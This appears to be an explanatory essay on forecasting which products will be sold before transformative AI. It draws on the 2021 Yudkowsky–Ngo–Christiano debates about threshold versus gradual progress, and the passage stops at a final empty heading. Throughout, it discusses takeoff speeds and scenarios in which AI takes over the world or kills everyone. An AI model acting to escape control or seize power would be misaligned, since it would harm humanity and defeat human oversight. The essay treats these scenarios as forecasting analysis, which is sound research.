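# Which technologies would be commercialised before transformative AI

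## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and about what people will be able to buy by then. Some expect household robots, AI-designed medicines and the services of automated scientists, while others expect products much like today's, with better chatbots. Forecasters can make this second disagreement concrete by predicting, for each technology, whether companies will sell it before transformative AI arrives. Most of the argument in this form comes from three researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance at the time of the main exchanges, and Paul Christiano.

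### From a date to an order

In 2017 Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. From the audience, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken before. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun stands for. For example, if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Programs at the time got 50 to 60% of these puzzles right, and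 the panellist who named them felt confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within months, one program had reached about 70%.

To name the *least* impressive thing that will not happen in two years, a forecaster has to estimate the limit of what might happen, which takes at least a rough picture of how the field is moving. Anyone can predict without such a picture that nobody will build a starship in that time. Yudkowsky complained that people who felt sure what AI could not do in decades should have had two-year answers ready.

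Forecast dates can also shift with the wording of the question. For a 2017 paper, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers. Respondents asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years, while those asked the same question about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Some of the 77-year gap may come from the survey's design, since the first group had just considered a series of single occupations, but such a large gap between near-synonyms gives little reason to think respondents had a firm date in mind.

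In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which technologies would come before AGI, instead of forecasting by date, in a long text conversation moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Ngo asked for the "most impressive technology you expect to be commercialised before AGI kills everyone", and said that a very rough guess would do. Yudkowsky suggested online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations, because someone can release those without waiting for big corporations or regulators. Ngo had expected something more advanced. He then asked about the most impressive technology that would *not* come first, and Yudkowsky pointed out that "Dyson spheres" (hypothetical shells that would capture all of a star's light) is always a right answer. The informative answer is again the least impressive technology that won't come first.

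Answering the question means estimating the probability that T(product) < T(transformative AI), where T is the date of arrival. A question about order is attractive because people who expect AGI in different decades can all answer it, but their answers still depend on both dates. Suppose two people think that a product needs ten more years of work. If one expects transformative AI in five years and the other in thirty, the first will answer "no, not first" and the second "yes", even though they agree about the product.

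Yudkowsky made a related objection that month to a graph in an essay by Christiano. When people who expect a slow take-off say that AI will have large effects "earlier", they mean earlier relative to when superintelligence comes within reach. But they usually expect that moment to come later too, so they expect the large effects later, counted from 2021, than people who expect a fast take-off do. Ngo's views on the shape and timing of take-off also shifted together in a later conversation with Yudkowsky. Thinking about what it would take to invent nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to a sharp jump at general intelligence, and it made him expect a longer wait for AGI. A longer wait leaves more time for people to do interesting things with narrow AI, the kind that handles one sort of task.

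### Demonstration, commercialisation, diffusion

A technology reaches *demonstration* when someone shows it working once, *commercialisation* when someone sells it, and *diffusion* when it comes into wide use. The 2021 conversation did not always distinguish between the three. Yudkowsky said that his model mainly rules out a wait of ten years or so in which companies perfect a technology, get it approved and spread it widely enough to visibly change GDP, but does not rule out first demonstrations in a laboratory. He expected the people who build AGI to be able to build a self-driving car if they wanted one, but thought that getting it approved and deployed before the end was "quite another matter". Ngo pointed out that OpenAI had already commercialised GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Yudkowsky replied that it had not done much for GDP. Both were right, because Ngo was talking about commercialisation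 and Yudkowsky about diffusion.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then moved partway back towards demonstration. Ngo said he was asking about impressive acts rather than GDP, to separate what AI can do from what regulators allow and from whether people use the AI they have. I think he was right to want these separated, but asking which technologies would be "commercialised" does not separate them.

A product can be missing from the market because no AI is good enough to design it, or because its lead time (the years between the start of work and lawful sale) is too long. Sale is still a better measure than demonstration or wide use, because it leaves a date and a public record. A company can stage a demonstration, and there is no agreed threshold for wide use.

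The question also has to specify the product. A paid taxi service that runs without drivers inside one mapped district counts as a commercialised self-driving car, but a car that takes its owner anywhere a human driver could is a different product and may come many years later. Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. In November he called this incautious, and preferred to say that he "would not be the least bit surprised" if this happened. He did not specify which kind of self-driving car he meant in either statement.

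Ngo tried to be this specific about the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In written comments that he and Yudkowsky exchanged later that September, Yudkowsky allowed that AI might pass restricted versions before the world ends, but not the unrestricted one. Ngo proposed three numbers: the judge's competence, as a percentile; the competence of the people the machine imitates; and the hours the judge spends preparing. He then asked for the highest values at which an AI could plausibly pass in time.

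The end point of the comparison also needs defining, because people mean different things by AGI. Yudkowsky often talks instead of "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that can build a nanosystem or biosystem that makes two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells but not molecules, and puts them on a plate. He thinks the hard part is inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain where it isn't easy to run lots of detailed simulations. He also thinks nobody will get an AI to do this without the world ending, which ties his definition to a forecast of catastrophe. "Transformative AI" has the advantage of leaving open whether the change is a catastrophe. AGI and transformative AI could also arrive at different times. If an AGI exists for five years before it transforms anything, technologies first sold in those years come after AGI but before transformative AI.

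### Two bounds, and an invented example

A forecaster's *lower bound* is the most impressive technology she is confident companies will sell before transformative AI. Her *upper bound* is the least impressive technology she is confident they will not sell before then. The technologies she is unsure about fall between the two.

In an invented example, Ines leans towards the *threshold view*, on which AI becomes transformative by crossing a sharp threshold and has few large effects beforehand. Oskar leans towards the *gradualist view*, on which weaker but still useful and profitable versions of each capability come first. They agree to rank six products from least to most impressive, and for every product, each of them gives a probability that somebody will sell it before transformative AI arrives.

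| Product | Ines | Oskar | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot that empties any dishwasher | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| Car that drives itself on any road in any weather | 90% | 97% | 7 |
| Service that solves open mathematical problems to order | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| AI-designed drug that halts Alzheimer's disease | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Therapy that adds ten healthy years of life | 10% | 45% | 35 |
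| Desktop factory that assembles goods atom by atom | 3% | 10% | 7 |

Here, "confident" means at least 90% for a yes and at most 10% for a no. Ines's lower bound is then the car and her upper bound is the therapy, while Oskar's lower bound is the drug and his upper bound is the atomic factory. They almost agree about nanotechnology and dishwashers. They disagree most about the drug, and to a lesser extent about the two products on either side of it.

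No product on the list gets a confident yes from Ines and a confident no from Oskar, or the reverse. Their bounds also depend on the cut-offs. At 95% and 5%, Ines's bounds become the robot and the factory, while Oskar's lower bound drops to the mathematics service and he no longer has an upper bound on the list.

Oskar and Ines disagree enough about the drug to bet on it. Suppose Oskar pays Ines 60 euros now, and she agrees to pay him 100 if the drug goes on sale before transformative AI arrives. By his probability, the bet is worth 90 euros, so he expects to gain 30. By hers, she will pay out 30 on average, so she also expects to gain 30. Before betting, they should compare their expected dates for transformative AI, because they may agree about how long the drug will take and disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive.

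Real answers are rarely this neat. For example, Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised" to see anime companions. That is far from 90% confidence, so strictly speaking it gives no lower bound.

### "Impressive" is not one scale

The example depends on Ines and Oskar having agreed on a ranking. Yudkowsky's answers show what can go wrong without one. In the comments of September 2021 he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that has been open since 1859, before the world ends. Earlier that month he had expected self-driving cars not to make it to market in time. People find driving much easier than proving the hypothesis, so if we treat both remarks as confident forecasts, his upper bound on what AI will do is below his lower bound, which makes no sense on a single scale. Some of the inconsistency comes from mixing stages, because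 a self-driving car needs a licence and a proof doesn't, but some would remain even without regulators.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Ngo noted that people once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, yet it was mastered by an algorithm that is essentially useless for anything in the real world. Systems that were still nowhere near general later succeeded at Go, StarCraft and protein folding. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how someone predicting the next big surprise in 2014 might well have picked self-driving cars over Go, after some sudden progress on the cars a few years before. But AI mastered Go in 2016, while the last 0.1% of driving conditions remained unsolved. Arithmetic is an older and clearer example, since, as Yudkowsky remarked, no amount of study lets a person pass for a calculator.

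Because of a selection effect, the impressive feats that machines manage first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. So when a machine manages one, it is partly because AI is stronger than expected and partly because the task was easier than expected, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Yudkowsky would replace the human scale with a scale of cognitive depth. He contrasts *shallow* cognition, which recombines learned patterns, with *deep* cognition, which forms new concepts and plans in unfamiliar domains. He would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced mathematics needed more depth than inventing nanotechnology. Ngo predicted in advance that mathematics, like Go, would yield to shallow methods, so the two hardly differ on this pair. But Ngo sees a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, and a forecaster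 who shares his view has less reason to expect a gap anywhere along the scale. It is safer not to rank technologies at all. Each forecaster can instead list the products they are confident will be commercialised before transformative AI and those they are confident will not, and the interesting products are the ones that two forecasters place on opposite lists.

### Who is left to keep score

Ngo's 2021 wording used everyone's death as the endpoint, so nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, noticed this problem in a comment on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Christiano had proposed to tell fast from slow take-off partly by the first year in which the world economy doubles. Shah began to treat this as something to watch for, then corrected himself, writing that "presumably we die before any 1 year doubling".

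The trouble starts well before any catastrophe. Until transformative AI arrives, a question can be settled with a yes if its product goes on sale, but it can't be settled with a no. If the Alzheimer's drug reaches pharmacies next year, Oskar scores; otherwise the question stays open. A tally of settled questions will therefore favour forecasters who expected many products, whether or not they are right about the rest. Ines's upper bound can be refuted while people are around to see it, but only the arrival of transformative AI can confirm it. The bet on the drug avoids part of this problem because Ines gets her 60 euros at the start. If she had agreed to be paid only when transformative AI arrived, and expected not to survive it, she would have had nothing to gain from the bet.

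One remedy is to put dates back in. Ines and Oskar can each say how likely it is that somebody sells the drug by the end of 2030, given that transformative AI has not arrived by then. A missing drug would then count against Oskar. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from the panel in 2017, but it requires a kind of knowledge that he does not claim to have. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed track records, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about the capabilities that would precede AGI. Yudkowsky said that none in particular came to mind, and that on his model of the future he is not supposed to know such things except in a "rare flash of predictability".

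## The case that little of consequence comes first

In 2021 Yudkowsky named some things that he expected AI not to do before AGI. He accepted, in comments to Ngo, that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis first, but he was "not so fine" with the idea of one first designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem", and thought it no coincidence that the nanomachinery could change the course of history while the proof could not.

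He also thought that no machine would pass the unrestricted Turing test before AGI. He asked Ngo to consider how smart a person would have to be to pose as an AGI in front of an AGI. The person would need all of an AGI's abilities on top of their own. By the same logic, a machine that could pass for human under any questioning would need every human ability, so it would already be an AGI.

Ngo expected much more from narrow systems. He thought that AIs well short of general intelligence would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

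Yudkowsky gave his reasons separately, and in a note to his first published conversation with Ngo, he asked people not to summarise any one of them as his main idea. Together, they form an argument that begins with what shallow thinking can do.

### What shallow thinking can do

Yudkowsky thought a shallow AI might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a claim about how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. Such an AI would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do. It would practise by self-play, memorise an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns, and search very deeply through ways to combine them. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out.

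Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a formal proof, so the AI gets reliable feedback on every attempt. Science is harder, for three reasons raised in the same conversation. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to come up with hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model the real world. And it will often have to design experiments, which takes planning, because their outcomes must distinguish between hypotheses. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not have to design experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a real step down from doing science.

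### What a new engineering science needs

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky listed throwing away generalisations that had governed previous answers and even previous questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. An AI would have to do all this in a field where it couldn't learn by practice. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network slightly after each batch of examples, and simulating a billion examples of nanomachines at work would take too much computing power. Ngo thought people would find clever ways round this, such as training a second, narrow system to produce the missing examples. Yudkowsky replied that the second system would need the same examples to learn from.

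They agreed that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, does only a small part of this work. It lacks the necessary concepts, and Yudkowsky added that it also lacks the machinery to invent or use them.

Ngo suggested that people had built early engines without much need for deep principles. Yudkowsky said this was false, because steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo conceded the point, perhaps too quickly. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, decades before Joseph Black's work on latent heat and more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. They wasted most of their fuel, but mine owners paid for them anyway, and better theory later helped engineers improve on them. If other technologies are like this, crude versions may go on sale before anyone understands the deep principles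 behind them.

### Why the inventor would already be general

Yudkowsky next claims that an AI able to invent a new engineering science could also do much else. In the first of the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversations, he compared such an AI to a system that drives red cars. In principle, somebody could build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first good red-car driver that gradient descent finds will drive blue cars too, because the two tasks have so much in common.

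Yudkowsky cites humans as evidence that very different tasks can share this much. Natural selection favoured ancestors who chipped good handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the resulting brains can also design nuclear power stations, an ability that selection never rewarded. He expects the skills behind nanotechnology to generalise in a similar way. In the later conversation with Ngo, he asked why an AI this powerful would not also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. He thought that training an AI on scientific papers until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology would probably take it "beyond the point of safe shallowness".

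This claim is about which kind of AI current methods will reach first. He thought a narrow nanoengineer was possible, and he counted one version of it among the more plausible "miracles" that could save the world. That version would be made of a vast number of overlapping shallow patterns and would be unaware of the bigger picture with humans in it.

Ngo thought an AI could have these abilities to a limited degree. He imagined one trained to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the results, but would forget what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. A company could sell an assistant like that.

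Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He pointed out that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), had handled about 4,000. He also thought that the machinery a task needs matters more than the size of the task. His example was that somebody in the sixteenth century would find making one mRNA vaccine nearly as hard as making a hundred million. He is right about vaccines, where almost all the difficulty is in the first dose, but planning seems to come in degrees. Yudkowsky himself called a cat a "baby consequentialist", meaning that it chooses its movements for their results in a small way.

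### Thresholds, in history and in arithmetic

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that complicated systems often have thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people imagine them as entirely smooth only when they don't know the details. His example was humanity, which he said crossed a threshold when it acquired communication, culture or something similar. He concluded that AI will also have some odd thresholds, though he didn't say which.

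Ngo's write-up of September 2021 had already offered an explanation of the human case that would not carry over to AI. He argued that human brains are too similar to chimpanzee brains, and diverged from them too recently, for evolution to have redesigned how we think. He attributed our success to bigger brains, some small adaptations for learning from one another (such as infants' focus on language and mimicry), and the rich culture we grow up in. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so later systems can't make a sudden gain by acquiring it. Humans will also fill in whatever AIs can't do, whereas our ancestors had no cleverer species to learn from. Ngo's account is a good reason not to expect this particular threshold again, but it doesn't rule out others. Yudkowsky gave an example of a difference in the other direction, which was that AI developers can run more and more of the same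 system, while human brains "don't scale and mesh".

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Ngo's write-up, described a more specific way a threshold could arise. An AI that makes fewer mistakes per step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one project in 23,000. At 99.9% it will finish 37% of them, and at 99.99% about 90%. Someone who tracked only how often the project was finished would see a sudden leap, even if accuracy per step had improved steadily.

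However, an AI that is 99% reliable at each step can already finish 37% of 100-step projects, and companies can sell it for that work. If the economy has paid work of every length, commercial use would grow gradually as reliability improves, rather than in one leap. The threshold view holds only if the shorter versions of a task are worth very little.

Yudkowsky and Soares still expected thresholds in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They cite a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of the tasks AIs can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but warn that smooth progress can still have drastic results. They compare this to nuclear fission, where the reaction peters out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average,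 but grows if the average is slightly more than one.

The fission comparison supports only part of the threshold view. Fission is a good model for a technology that has few products before the threshold, because no commercial power station runs on a chain reaction that dies out. But it is a poor model for a threshold that arrives without warning, because physicists can see the threshold coming. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, and k is below 1, then a single neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team used this growth to anticipate the threshold in Chicago in 1942.

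### "Mostly human plus one thing"

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that people will fill the gaps in what AI can do, but saw this as a reason to expect less change. In their later conversation, he said that AI before AGI won't be powerful enough to support whole new activities that require many different abilities humans lack. He expected it to support industries that are "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does", and people to take the profits from these without trying anything more ambitious. He admitted that he has trouble understanding why almost all CEOs are like this, since he isn't, but he thought that they observably are. He also expected regulation to steer them towards products like AI companions, and GDP to change little.

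This account leaves room for many products, which could include the Alzheimer's drug to which Ines gave 30% and Oskar 90%. A company that uses an AI to choose the molecule and leaves everything else to its chemists, doctors and lawyers is "mostly human plus one thing". If choosing the molecule was what held the drug back, the company may well succeed. The argument about depth therefore gives Ines little reason to go as low as 30%. She would need another reason, such as a short time between useful AI and AGI.

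Yudkowsky's view of science might help her. He thinks science involves some very shallow steps, lots of medium ones and occasional very deep ones, and that it doesn't work unless all of them are available. So an AI that does only the shallow and medium steps will leave researchers waiting for the deep ones. If AI does all the other steps instantly, science goes ten times faster when the deep steps take up a tenth of the time a discovery needs, but only 11% faster when they take up nine tenths.

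### What is true by definition

Parts of Yudkowsky's list are true almost by definition. If some kind of nanomachinery is powerful enough to transform the world, then an AI that can design it is already transformative, or will be as soon as somebody uses the design. Nobody can spend years selling that AI's designs before transformative AI arrives, whatever is true about shallow and deep thinking, though people might still invent the machinery without AI. An AI with every human ability is an AGI by most definitions, so no AI can pass the unrestricted Turing test long before AGI arrives. Gradualists can accept all of this, and Oskar gives the desktop atomic factory only 10%.

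The empirical claim is that companies won't sell anything just *short* of these technologies. A product that depends on AI design will come first only if

T(AI can design it) + lead time < T(transformative AI).

A product may fail to reach the market before transformative AI because shallow AI can never design it, so the first AI that can is already general. It may also fail because AI becomes able to design it earlier, but too late to bring it to market in time. In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that less than five years would pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody scaled it up. A product that needed human-level AI and then took six years to bring to market would miss that window even if AI improved perfectly smoothly. Its absence would therefore be little evidence about depth.

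In another of the September conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares described Yudkowsky as pretty confident that there is no "half-capable" stage between shallow memorisers and dangerous planners, or at least that humanity won't move through it slowly. Yudkowsky answered that if such a stage did happen, he wouldn't get to "yell at reality". In November he added that this understated his view. He would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which people had systems that could dramatically increase world GDP and used them to do so. But he said that no single dramatic principle forbids it, and that several undramatic things would have to go differently from how he expects.

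In 2008 he had argued mainly about AI that improves itself, and had missed how far ordinary systems could get with more computing power. He told Ngo that he could plausibly be wrong about other things in similar ways. Ngo thought he was wrong in a similar way, and that his argument about planning again relied too much on one powerful abstraction.

### Ordinary people and great scientists

Yudkowsky usually sees the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very small, because both have human brains and the range of possible minds is vast. In the later conversation, Ngo objected that he expected narrow AI to become better at scientific research than a village idiot before anyone builds AGI. If Yudkowsky also thinks that narrow AI won't surpass human scientists, its limit must fall in the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein, which would be an odd coincidence.

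Ngo had earlier asked Yudkowsky to imagine a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, to show how far a specialist might get. Ngo claimed that this species would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture. He also conceded that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. But he avoided the coincidence mostly by lowering the limit, saying he suspected that AI without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and it is, because it puts the limit well below the level Yudkowsky needed for the rest of his argument.

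Ngo and Yudkowsky then tried to test it on GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought the stereotypical village idiot was a poor comparison because such a mind is damaged and missing particular parts, so Ngo proposed a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. GPT-3 could at least recognise the terms of economics, which most people can't. Yudkowsky put this down to wide reading, and thought that a person at the 10th percentile could learn to write better nonsense than GPT-3 about a narrow field if paid to spend a year on it. Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that an AI could do this without being able to do science, as long as it had read its points somewhere. He added that universities already contain "publication factories", whose many papers add up to little real progress.

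Ngo recognised that if Yudkowsky doesn't trust peer review, a narrow AI that produces well-reviewed papers is no evidence against him. Ngo thought this position was reasonable but made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently. Commercial products avoid some of this difficulty, because a drug has to work regardless of what reviewers thought of the paper.

Yudkowsky may have given a better answer to the coincidence later in the same conversation. Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, and Yudkowsky said it might never get much further than it has today. Ngo thought it would be surprising if humans happened to be within 30 points of getting stuck. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", because if less intelligence had been enough, a less intelligent species would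 have got there first. This is a reason to expect the minimum intelligence for science to lie within the human range, close to the level of the best scientists. But it assumes that AI will have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and Ngo's example of specialised chimpanzees is meant to cast doubt on that.

### The fast, shallow scientist

Yudkowsky told Ngo how he could imagine being wrong. He said that AI companies could buy more shallow thinking than ever before, and that people were looking for surprising ways to use it. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't start producing reasonable and correct science papers. For GPT-5, which he took to be the same design with more layers and more training, his answer was still "largely 'nope'". He was less certain about whether people would find some way to get science out of shallow systems within five years, perhaps by having an AI think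 "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He couldn't absolutely rule this out, but insisted that it would still be a surprise even though he could imagine it.

A scientist of this kind would badly damage the threshold view, because companies could sell its work for years without anybody having built a general mind. But if one appeared, Yudkowsky would first ask whether its shallow patterns had added up to something deep. The argument could then become circular, because if doing science is enough to show that a system is deep, no shallow system can do science by definition.

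The first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky includes a test of depth that would avoid this, because it doesn't depend on scientific success. They roughly agreed that a shallow system should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky was about to illustrate this with a future model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He stopped himself because Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that these two abilities are very close together. So even in 2021, the test gave less clear results than the contrast between shallow and deep would suggest.

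A later debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, contains a stricter version of the contrast. On this version, a child mostly works out the concept of a chair independently and then attaches the word to it, while language models and image generators don't form concepts this way. People who ask whether AGI is near are really asking about this ability. Inventing nanotechnology may also require it, but a company can sell many things that use only concepts people already have.

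## The case that progress is gradual and much comes first

Ngo expects AI to master theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of research before AGI. Most of this work uses concepts that people already have. Companies can sell most of these abilities as software, which takes much less time to bring to market than a drug or a car. So if Ngo is right, many such products will be on sale before transformative AI arrives.

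Ngo's main reason was based on how neural networks learn. A network can store a few patterns separately, but to store more it has to represent what they have in common and infer some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the network gradually builds a model of the world. Yudkowsky agreed that networks learn abstractions this way, but he didn't think it followed that GPT-like systems could keep going until they matched human depth, since earlier designs had struggled with patterns that GPT-3 could handle. Ngo admitted that his position lost some credit for being post hoc, because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models came out.

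He also expected saleable abilities early because he thought AIs would learn first from text, code and video, then from rewards for doing well on bounded tasks, and only much later from pursuing long-term goals in rich environments. Feedback on long-term goals is slow in the real world, and he expected good artificial environments to be hard to build. Bounded tasks are roughly what customers pay for, so in this order many products would come before the most dangerous systems. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments. He expected developers to find it easier to make them more challenging than to make AIs smarter, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

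Ngo thought that real-world tasks would be almost as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions, even at human level, as science is for chimpanzees. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted this because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing research. If she is right, a good question-answering product is already fairly close to an AI that acts, and the period of useful but limited products could be short.

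### Worse versions, sold earlier

The view that AI will progress gradually is older than this debate. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts that in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would arrive like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention helping people build the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

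Ten years later, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made an economic case for the view. It argued that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to work out, so if many people are trying to build something and a slightly worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. Christiano added that AI slightly worse than incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, and he expected investors to notice. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and earn six months of absurd profits.

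Humans look like a counterexample to gradual progress, since they can do vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. Christiano answered that natural selection never rewarded chimpanzees for being useful in the way that developers reward AI. Alexander compared this to a company whose sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it sets up its first sales department, but only because everyone had ignored an obvious source of profit for years. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's answer explained away the most important evidence available. He said that, whatever selection rewarded, humans show that a small change to a design can produce a large jump in ability.

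Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November. He asked for an example of a company that preceded Amazon with nearly all of the same ideas and was now worth a tenth as much, or of a cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions. Amazon and Bitcoin are good counterexamples to a claim about impact, but weaker ones to a claim about when products first go on sale. Book Stacks Unlimited, in Cleveland, was selling books online in 1992, two years before Bezos founded Amazon. It never came near a tenth of Amazon's size, but anyone who had forecast in 1990 that online bookselling would come before Amazon would have been right.

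Yudkowsky more or less grants this. He accepted that somebody might use precursor technology to build a superhuman translator, sell it for six months in a lightly regulated market and make a lot of money. He answered "SO WHAT", because he thinks everyone still dies. That is a fair response if the question is whether we survive, but the translator would be an example of a technology people could buy before transformative AI.

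A bigger problem is that Christiano argues for an order of events but doesn't estimate the time between them. As Yudkowsky complained, "before" can mean five years or five days. A company can sell translation software almost as soon as it works, but a drug that an AI designs six months before transformative AI arrives will still be in testing.

Carl Shulman, who had commented on Ngo's write-up, used data on market shares and innovation to estimate that leaders in cutting-edge technology are roughly months to a few years ahead of their followers. The subject came up because Yudkowsky had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite almost unlimited money. This raised the question of why the leading AI project should have close rivals when people with nearly the same brains can differ so much. Christiano replied that he forecasts technologies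 from other technologies rather than from people. Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain Jobs, because people who are extreme in several ways at once are very rare. For example, someone who is one in a thousand on each of three unrelated traits is one in a billion, so only about eight such people are alive. If technology leaders are only months to a few years ahead, there will usually be weaker rivals to whatever the leader has, but they may not appear early enough for products with long lead times.

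### How crowded the field is

Christiano expected sudden jumps mainly in fields where few people are working. He thought Go programs were able to improve so much because there had been so little investment in computer Go before DeepMind. As more people and money go into a problem, they use up the easy gains and leave less for a small team with a clever idea to find. Large returns attract people, so the problems whose solutions would transform the world should become the most crowded.

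The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, first tested it on translation. When Christiano looked up their results during the conversation, it seemed to have cut training compute about a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view, along with DeepMind's work on protein folding. But he still predicted that such gains would shrink. He guessed that the largest gain from a single innovation was already below tenfold for translation, and would be below twofold for transformative tasks by the time anyone could do them. Yudkowsky expected more wins as big as the transformer, and thought AGI would need at least one more big insight, "maybe 2-4".

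Christiano also said what would make him suspect that Yudkowsky was right. One sign would be AI that should be able to run a fully automated factory for building factories, but that companies hardly used. Another would be AI that could fully replace human programmers while investors put little money into improving it. In both cases, nobody would be properly exploiting a valuable ability, which should be rare if his argument is right.

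### People fill the gaps

Suppose an AI can do nine of the ten tasks in a job. It may be worthless by itself because it can't finish the job, but if a person does the tenth task, the AI is worth paying for. This is why Ngo didn't expect many thresholds in AI's impact. If people fill the gaps, each new ability can be useful as soon as it arrives.

A simple model shows how much smoothing to expect. Let *a* be the share of a job's working time that AI takes over, and suppose that AI does its share instantly and people do the rest. Each worker can then finish 1/(1 − *a*) times as many jobs:

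| Share done by AI | Jobs finished per worker |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The same formula gives the length of a neutron chain in a reactor just short of the threshold. Gap-filling therefore gives companies something to sell from early on, but the gains still rise very steeply near the end, and at 100% people no longer limit the output. Gradualists can accept that the last stage will be wild. Christiano and Shulman both expected this, and Shulman thought feedback from AI into AI research would be enough to cause it. He saw no reason to also assume an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

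The model also assumes that people can easily take over where the AI leaves off. Finishing a half-drafted contract is simple, but finishing a long proof that nobody understands may take more time than starting again. The model further assumes that AI keeps working inside the human economy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that a possible crux is whether AGI will quickly decouple from human culture or whether culture will remain its main environment for at least a decade. If it decouples quickly, people will soon have no gaps to fill.

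Even a gradual rise in AI capability can be too quick for some products to reach the market first. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) contrasts this kind of rise with one in which AI stays far below human level until somebody has a single key insight, and then reaches human level or beyond. The difference matters a lot for software, because three years is plenty of time to build and sell it, but it may not matter for a drug with a long lead time.

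### Has the first flight already happened?

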